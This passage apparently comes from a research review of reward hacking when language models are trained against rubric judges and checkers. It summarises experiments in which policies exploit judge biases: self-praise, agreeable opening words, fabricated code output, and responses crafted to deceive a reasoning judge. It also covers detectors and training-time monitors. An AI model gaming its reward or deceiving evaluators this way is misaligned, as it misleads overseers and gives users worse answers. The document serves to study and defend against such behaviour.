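Reversals that affected single responses lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while those that affected whole groups lowered it by at most 1.4. These figures are rough, since most come from one or two runs and the evaluation had only 90 problems. But the pattern is consistent with the large advantages that a single flip creates in an otherwise tied group. Eight responses with three tests each give 24 results per group, and only 8% of groups would have none reversed. Random flips by a rubric judge also mostly affect single responses, so the finding that training tolerates reversals on 40% of questions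 is a poor guide to what a rubric run can withstand.

The effect of random errors also depends on the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for drifting from the original model and no clipping, in which independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. The drift penalty can also make the final accuracy depend on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

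Training on entirely random rewards, with a J of 0, produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes code-style reasoning. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Under either explanation, training changed the policy's behaviour without teaching it a preference of the judge, because random rewards don't reflect any preference.

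### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and learnable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Some errors were random. Others made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word, or reject correct answers written in a common format. The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

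| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Credits half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Credits answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Credits an agreeable opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Credits a word associated with programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

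The random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo had not caught up by the end of training. The triggered false positives did far more damage. Models rewarded for the agreeable word began their responses with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy stopped improving because nearly every response now earned full reward. Models rewarded for the programming word wrote code-like text and made up its output. The reward had also taught them the way of answering that came with the word, which here replaced the arithmetic. The pattern held across three training runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

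To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's "conditional advantage". This is the average advantage, under the exact checker, of responses that contain the trigger. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

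| Phrase's starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

If a phrase that earns false reward tends to appear in good answers, it spreads with them and causes a plateau. If it tends to appear in bad answers and is rare, correct answers displace it before the policy can exploit it, but when it is common, the false reward can come to dominate training.

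A policy also has to produce a trigger before it can learn to use it. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the programming word during training, so its checker never made the error and training proceeded normally. Error rates measured before training do not show this difference and can even be misleading. Crediting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer initial errors than crediting both sides, but led to worse results.

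The researchers then made the checker respond to the programming word only some of the time. At 80%, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the word. At the 50% rate, a wrong answer with the word receives 0.5 on average, while an accurate policy receives about 0.9 from real arithmetic. The trigger still had a positive b, but using it lost more reward through lower quality than it gained. This offers little reassurance about a judge that prefers one phrasing of good medical advice to another, because the policy can change the phrasing without lowering quality, so no loss of reward offsets even a small and unreliable preference.

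The policy can also learn to avoid false negatives that depend on the text. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Accuracy can recover in such cases, but the model ends up writing in a way the checker accepts.

Some systematic false positives do not spread during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained three families of models with weak program tests that accepted some faulty code. The weak tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in particular tasks. The policy cannot reuse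 a gap in one problem's tests on other problems, but it may be able to exploit a rubric judge's bias toward certain wording on every prompt.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when wrongly credited responses gain ground on correct ones. Their model has a fixed checker that never refuses a correct response. Let g_C, g_W and g_R be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly credited and refused responses, and let h be the wrongly credited share of all credited responses. That share grows exactly when

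$$(g_W-g_C)\cdot(g_C-g_R) + h\,\lVert g_W-g_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over refused ones also favour wrongly credited responses over correct ones. The second is never negative and increases with h, so exploitation can reinforce itself once it is common. This can happen even though the checker gives correct and wrongly credited responses the same reward of 1. The condition applies only to the current policy, and growth can stop or reverse as the directions change.

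### Planted preferences in a rubric judge

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with rubrics in a test environment called CHERRL. It uses two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the response against the rubric and gives a clean reward between 0 and 1. The other checks only for a planted feature and adds 0.5 if it finds it. The researchers train the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the total and track the clean reward separately.

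They planted four preferences: for certain words, for warm closing phrases, for praise of the response itself, and for a fixed structure. They tested each on medical questions from HealthBench and on detailed instructions from a dataset called VerInstruct, making eight runs. They counted hacking as having started once the total reward had diverged from the clean reward and the preferred feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent starting point.

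| Training data | Planted preference | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | None seen | – |
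| HealthBench | Fixed structure | None seen | – |

The odds ratio is the odds of the feature in good responses (those with a clean reward above 0.5) divided by its odds in the rest, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor responses. Wang and colleagues argue that a feature with a high ratio spreads early because training reinforces it along with good answers. Conditional advantage plays a similar role in the arithmetic experiments.

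The ordering supports them, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between the ratio and the starting step, but there are only six runs, and the measurement window ends just eight steps before the earliest start. The researchers suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, but the ratio does not measure how common a feature is, and they report no ratios for those two runs. The size of the bonus also matters. For certain words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

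Once hacking began, it spread faster when the model could easily produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the run with the fixed structure, which the untrained model produced in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus did not speed up its spread.

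The hacked models lost real ability. On HealthBench, training without a planted preference raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise preference lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares responses, some hacked models scored no worse than the clean model, possibly because that judge has some of the same biases.

CHERRL shows that a policy can find a judge's preference without any hint that it exists. It does not show how quickly a policy would find a preference that was not planted, because the planted bonus of 0.5 is larger than most single criteria could add and depends on a feature that the second judge was told to look for. Showing which preferences real judges have requires evidence from rubric training without planted ones.

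### Detecting exploitation from training logs

The same study tested the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a tool-using language model that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from a training run, but not the clean reward. It compares early and late responses, guesses which feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

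Over the six hacked runs, the detector's best version misestimated the step at which hacking began by a total of 120 steps, an average of 20 per run, and cost about five cents per run. General coding agents given the same logs were off by totals of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that read sampled steps in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The evaluation did not include the two unhacked runs or any run without a planted preference, so the detector's false-alarm rate is unknown.

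Moya and colleagues prove a limit on what can be learned from such logs. Even a record of every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient would look the same whether the credited responses were all correct or included some errors, because training never uses a response's true correctness. No method can distinguish these cases using the record alone. The detector in CHERRL avoids this limit because its language model already encodes the fact that self-praise does not improve medical advice. It would be less useful against an error that both its model and the judge make. To reduce errors without losing correct responses, Moya and colleagues add audits that establish the true correctness of some credited responses.

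A trusted check can also help without identifying the error. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on every tenth step, most of the harm from plateau-causing triggers disappeared. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy still used the trigger, but combined it with correct arithmetic.

### Rephrasing a trained policy's answers

The most direct test for learned wording is to rephrase the trained policy's answers and score them again. If the rephrased answer y′ has the same quality as y, the q terms cancel, and on average

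$$s(y)-s(y') = b(y)-b(y')$$

A large drop means that the policy had found wording with an unusually high b. A gain that came from better content should survive.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran this test on a small Qwen model trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. The reward came from a process reward model, a network that scores the steps of a solution instead of checking its final answer. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered the average to 0.472, removing 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

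Much of the 57% of the gain that survived rephrasing probably came from features that rephrasing leaves in place, such as an elaborate chain of steps, rather than from better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. The experiment also has no reported control for how rephrasing affected the untrained model's solutions. If rephrasing itself made solutions slightly worse, 43% would overstate the effect of learned wording.

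A separate test suggests that the rewriting did little harm. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions that no policy had optimised against the reward model, and the average score from a larger reward model in the same series fell by only 0.02. The difference between this and 0.169 matters for every flip rate measured on ordinary text, because wording can seem to have almost no effect on a scorer's output until a policy has searched for wording that scores well.

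The same test would work for a policy trained on a checklist. The judge would check both the original and the rephrased answers against each criterion. Rephrasing the untrained policy's answers too would add the missing control. If rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score more than the untrained policy's, the difference would measure how much of the trained policy's reward came from wording it had learned.

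## What models trained on rubrics have exploited

Wang and colleagues planted a bonus that their policy could exploit. An ordinary judge has no planted bonus, so a policy can exploit only the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a policy gains from those mistakes by training it on the same rubrics with a weak judge and with a strong one.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The researchers used GRPO to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The training judge's score is the proxy reward. The reference reward comes from three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which judged the same responses against the same rubrics. The same formula turned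 both sets of verdicts into rewards, so any gap between the proxy and reference rewards comes from the judges.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the policy's new credit was undeserved. On 300 test prompts, they picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had refused 25 steps earlier. They called such a credit incorrect only if all three reference judges rejected it. For prompt i and criterion k, let w be the weight, N be 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and U be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. The exploitation rate at checkpoint t is

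$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}\,U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}}$$

Suppose the answer to the chest-pain question newly earns credit for naming symptoms (weight 3) and for advising rest (weight 2), and all three reference judges reject the credit for rest. The exploitation rate is then 2/5, or 40%.

| Field and training judge | Wrongly credited before training | Wrongly refused before training | Exploitation rate |
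|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, nearly two thirds of the newly earned rubric weight was undeserved, although the judge had wrongly credited only a tenth of criteria before training. The earlier figure counts all criteria, while the later one counts only new credits, which is where the policy's gains come from. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better on this measure. Their undeserved share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger models earned higher reference rewards.

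The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy has not learned to exploit the judge. A random flip from no to yes also counts as a new credit, and such flips make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. Comparing the proxy and reference rewards gives better evidence. Random errors at fixed rates only shrink real improvement, so they should make the proxy reward rise by less than true performance on the rubric. They cannot produce the results with GPT-4o-mini, where the proxy reward rose much more than the reference reward. In medicine, the reference reward climbed from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the proxy reward kept rising to the end of training or very close to it.

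The policies diverged in the same way on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits under GPT-OSS-120B, but some of those rejections may be the panel's mistakes rather than the judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. On macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, the same as the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller contrasts.

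### What the judges got wrong

The training judge gave 53,447 incorrect credits across the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and described in one sentence which requirement the training judge had failed to enforce. The descriptions fell into three groups. The examples here are invented, based on the chest-pain question.

| Error | Share | Illustration |
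|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for rest and loosened clothing, and the response mentions only rest |
| Something implied treated as stated | 34.6% | The response says "while the ambulance is on its way", and the judge credits "tells the user to call emergency services now" |
| Matching that is too loose | 29.4% | The response discusses chest pain in general, and the judge credits "names symptoms that point to a heart attack" |

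GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have become better at getting many kinds of undeserved credit at once, whereas in the planted experiments a single feature spread through the responses. Some of the similarity in the mix may come from the method, since one model wrote all the descriptions.

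In all three groups the response lacks something that the criterion requires, so these errors differ from verdicts that flip between two versions with the same meaning. Wording can still trigger some of them. A response that never advises calling an ambulance is more likely to get credit for that advice if it mentions an ambulance in passing. A judge that matches too loosely may also accept a response that only uses the topic's vocabulary. When a judge credits a compound criterion that is only half met, the error probably depends more on the missing content than on wording, although a confident summary could help to hide the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues did not reword the responses, so it is unknown how much of the exploitation depended on phrasing.

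A test of verdict stability could miss all of these errors, just as it would miss a judge that always answers yes.

The wording of a criterion also affects the verdict. Under the grading prompt, every judge had to credit a criterion only if the response met all its parts, except for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". A response therefore meets "names warning signs, including sweating and breathlessness" by naming either one, but must name both to meet "names sweating and breathlessness as warning signs". A rubric writer could easily treat the two phrasings as interchangeable.

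### A warning signal that needs no outside judge

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal computed from the policy alone, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds those same responses with the rubric in its prompt and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

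$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric and assigns them a lower probability without it. If the average log-probability is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write with the rubric.

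The responses written with the rubric were good, at least by the rubric's standard, as the signal requires. On medical prompts, the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubric. That is about twice the highest reward that training without the rubric in view reached at any checkpoint with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The reward with the rubric in view also stayed high throughout training, so the gap could close only if the policy's ordinary answers became more like the responses written with the rubric.

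Within each of the four runs, the gap and the reference reward correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or reversed around when the reference reward peaked, while with the strong judge it kept closing until the end of the run. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across all three policy sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by proxy reward.

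The timing of the peaks is more persuasive than the correlations, because two series that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The peaks coincided exactly for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, while for the largest policy the gap peaked 75 steps before the other series. However, the gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect faults in the rubric itself.

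### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores could solve the problem of weak judges. Their reference was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the previous experiment. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before answering. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was an expected score from 0 to 9 for the whole response, not a sum of yes/no verdicts.

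Policies exploited every judge that did not reason, at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read 100 responses by the best-scoring policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy in all of them. The responses did not do what the user asked, but they contained text that led the judge to rate them highly. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times, in part to target this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it. GPT-4.1, which was not used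 in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt. The table shows how well each of four judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed responses, and what happened when that judge was used to train policies. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

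| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Did policies keep scoring well with GPT-OSS-120B? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Yes, by deceiving it |

The judge with rubrics agreed best with the reference on fixed responses, yet policies exploited it in training. The way the judge in the last row of the table learned plausibly explains that row's result. It copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so it may have copied its weaknesses too. A policy that learned to get undeserved high scores from the small judge could then get them from GPT-OSS-120B as well.

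These results make the flat exploitation rates under GPT-OSS-120B less reassuring. Those runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, and here the deceptive strategy became much more common only after step 700, although steps in the two studies are not directly comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of different models as their reference, which makes a shared weakness less likely, but GPT-4.1 is also from outside the Qwen3 family and still gave the deceptive responses high scores. A rising score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement until somebody has read the responses.

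### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can gain undeserved reward even when every verdict is correct, because a rubric never lists everything that matters. Suppose two answers to the chest-pain question meet all four criteria, but one adds that chest pain that fades is harmless, a false and dangerous claim that no criterion covers. A perfect judge would give both answers 1.0 every time, however the criteria were worded, so making verdicts more stable would not help.

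Mahmoud and colleagues separated this cause from judge error by having the three reference judges compare answers from the untrained model and the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority preferred the trained model's answer with the rubric and the untrained model's without it. The reverse happened on 8.

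On a scale of 1 to 7, the rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and under 9% to criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out.

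| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A number of items appear | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Something does not appear | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

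Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, improved most. Responses also grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of false claims did not clearly rise with the score on these criteria, so the policy may have made more claims at a similar error rate. These are correlations, and no run tested whether a rubric that gave mistakes more weight would have prevented the decline.

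The judges without a rubric had biases too. Their instructions listed conciseness and factual correctness among five qualities to rate, and told them to rate a long list containing errors below a shorter accurate answer. Judges with these instructions will tend to give lower ratings to what rubric training produces, whereas a person who wanted a thorough answer might prefer the trained model's. All the preferences also come from language models. The conflict was much milder on HealthBench prompts, where the rubrics place more weight on faults. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts with clear winners.

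Comparing the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) with the strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. The remaining decline includes the effects of incomplete rubrics and the strong judge's own errors, in unknown proportions.

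The two causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rubric rewards to write stories. Its score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray non-English fragments appeared in its stories. The rubrics may not have mentioned such faults, or the judge may have overlooked them. Checking the verdicts against the rubric would show which happened, and therefore whether to add a criterion or replace the judge.

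### Answers that copy their sources

A correct verdict can reward the wrong behaviour, such as copying. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using documents that a search has supplied. A natural criterion is faithfulness, which requires the documents to support every claim. A sentence copied from a document meets this criterion even if it doesn't answer the question.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) measured the incentive to copy. The checker that supplied the reward marked sentences the model wrote itself as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones. GRPO assigns one advantage to each response, so it barely distinguishes copied sentences from well-supported original ones.

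The usual defences against copying caused other problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying at its initial level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. A direct penalty on copying led the model to decline most questions. Copying, refusing and writing emptier answers all have the same origin, since a model that makes fewer claims of its own gives the checker fewer to reject. The study's own method gives credit only for sentences that are original and supported and that add information beyond the question.

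*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) found that a defence against gaming can increase copying. The experiment tested two defences, a cleaning step and a formatting penalty that levels off, using neither, each alone, and both, with the same six random seeds for each combination. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the format penalty. The rewards were easily computed measures of word overlap that stood in for a judge's criteria, so the results concern the criteria more than any particular judge.

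Copying also lowered accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, the trained policies stated the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. A judge that checked only faithfulness would have rated the copied answers highly. Copying did the most harm when it replaced the answer. Policies stayed accurate when they answered first and copied afterwards, or when they repeated the question in a marked section, so some reward gaming does little harm beyond making responses longer.

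Copying also made the evaluation less reliable. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic score, returned no result for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained model. Averaging the scores that were returned leaves out many of the answers most affected by copying.

### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

Language models write most training rubrics because people rarely have time to write one for every prompt, and the models can build a mistake into the reward before training begins. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes with 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One asks for a single percentage chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. An honest answer explains that the evidence gives no such figure.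 A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no chance. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that asserted this figure, but 36 to the honest answer.

In the full test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer. A rubric counted as exploited if the answer scored at least as high as a prepared honest one and Claude Opus 5, in a separate check, found that the answer broke the rules for what the evidence permits. Across 150 questions, 8% of the rubrics by the best of eleven rubric-writing models were exploited, compared with 26% of those by the worst. On 45 hard questions, chosen because rubrics by at least two of three models had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the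 rules exactly were exploited on none of the 45, so honest answers to these questions can win if the rubric's writer knows what the evidence permits.

The outcome often depended on which rubric a model happened to write. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics from the same instructions for each of the 45 hard questions, and on 27 questions, some but not all of the rubrics were exploited. Chance in the other steps probably contributed, since 3 of 22 outcomes changed when the researchers reran the process under identical conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote three rubrics per question and had mixed outcomes on 7 and 12 questions, respectively. Mixed outcomes were less likely for these two models because they wrote fewer rubrics per question and those rubrics failed more than 80% of the time.

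Rubrics vary randomly when a model writes them, but a training set usually keeps only one per prompt. A mistake in that rubric therefore rewards the same wrong answer every time the prompt comes up. Judging each response several times, or with several wordings of the instructions, cannot average the mistake away. A mistake about ivermectin, like a gap in one problem's tests, gives the policy little to reuse on other prompts. A tendency that many rubrics share, such as giving more credit for a definite answer than for an admission of doubt, would be easier to learn.

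A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence only partly helped. On the hard questions, it lowered the exploitation rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance would explain.

These rates measure what a rubric would reward, but they don't show whether a policy would learn to produce it. The study trained no policy, and the model that wrote the answers could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally cannot. The rates also depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and judge's scores. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol.

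## Graded and soft scores in place of yes or no

A yes/no verdict gives a response the same credit whether it barely meets a criterion or meets it completely. Graded and soft scores keep some of that difference, which could help training in three ways. Fewer groups of responses might end in a tie, so more prompts would provide a training signal. The reward might have less random variance, because a small shift in the judge's assessment would no longer change the reward by a criterion's full weight. The reward might also be harder to exploit. One benefit can come without the others, and breaking ties can make exploitation easier.

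### Five ways to keep more than a yes or a no

With a middle grade, the judge chooses between not met, partly met and met, scored 0, 0.5 and 1. If "seated and still" partly meets the chest-pain criterion on rest, response B earns 0.9 instead of 0.8. Crossing a threshold now changes the reward by only half the criterion's weight, but there are two thresholds instead of one. In the threshold model with evenly spread scores, a shift of 0.04 in the inner score therefore still changes the grade by 0.04 on average. The average squared change halves, from 0.04 to 0.02, and would fall to 0.0016 with a continuous score.

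The trainer uses the probability of "yes" as the score instead of the written verdict. Suppose this probability is 0.55 for response B's advice about rest and 0.45 after a rewording. At temperature zero, the hard verdict drops from 1 to 0 and lowers the reward by 0.2, while the soft score drops by 0.1 and lowers the reward by 0.02.

If a judge does not expose its word probabilities, a trainer can ask it the same question several times and use the share of yes answers as the score. Near 0.5, that share has a standard error of about 0.18 with eight answers and 0.10 with 25, so eight answers are too few to reliably detect a move from 0.55 to 0.45. Soft scores add little to a yes or no verdict when the judge reasons first and then gives nearly all the probability to one answer.

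When the judge uses a numerical scale, the trainer computes an expected rating by multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to ratings of 7, 8 and 9, the expected rating is 8.0. If a rewording changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the expected rating falls to 7.85, while the most likely rating falls from 8 to 7.

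**Partial credit across checks.** This approach keeps each verdict at yes or no and grades only the total. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the share of checks met a "soft" reward, but they turn the judge's answers on each check into a hard 0 or 1. A flip on the rest criterion therefore still changes the reward by that criterion's full weight.

**Weights that reflect how well criteria separate responses.** Yazdani and colleagues describe two such methods. POW3R adjusts human-assigned weights according to how much the verdicts differ between the current responses, and DIVA weights soft scores by their variance. Their own method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from which questions the student answered correctly. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets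 how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. A response of quality z passes with probability Φ(a(z − b)). A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \Big[\sum_j \log P(v_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\Big]$$

The last term pulls the estimate towards the average.

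A response that omits the ambulance but meets the other three chest-pain criteria earns 0.6 from the weighted sum, and so does one that advises only an ambulance and rest. If every criterion had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and σ were 1, RRT would give the first response 0.47 and the second 0. It would favour the first because its formula does not include the rubric's weights. Estimated difficulties and discriminations could reverse that order, but they measure how informative a criterion is, not how much it matters to a patient. Yazdani and colleagues intend the method for rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality.

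### Fewer tied groups

The clearest evidence on ties comes from the heart-medicine study, in which Ahmadi and colleagues applied eight reward formulas to the same judge verdicts on 6,000 responses from GRPO training. A pass/fail reward for the whole rubric gave credit to 21 responses, or 0.35%, while the linear score and both of the researchers' own graded rewards gave credit to 62.2%. Some responses with a normalised score near 0.9 earned nothing under pass/fail. Each of the 1,000 training steps used six responses to one prompt, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have been tied at zero under pass/fail.

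This compares partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring, and each individual verdict was still yes or no. The researchers also did not train a model on the pass/fail reward. In *AdvancedIF*, all-or-nothing training did better than partial credit, which is possible when enough responses pass the whole rubric for groups to differ.

Ahmadi and colleagues trained models on several graded rewards. On 500 heart-related HealthBench conversations, accuracy rose from 36.2% before this training to about 50% with each of their own two rewards, but only to 39.6% with the explicit weighted sum from *Rubrics as Rewards*. That sum also gives partial credit, so partial credit alone cannot explain the gap. The researchers attribute the gap partly to a bonus for prompts with longer rubrics. However, the bonus multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard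 deviation of those rewards.

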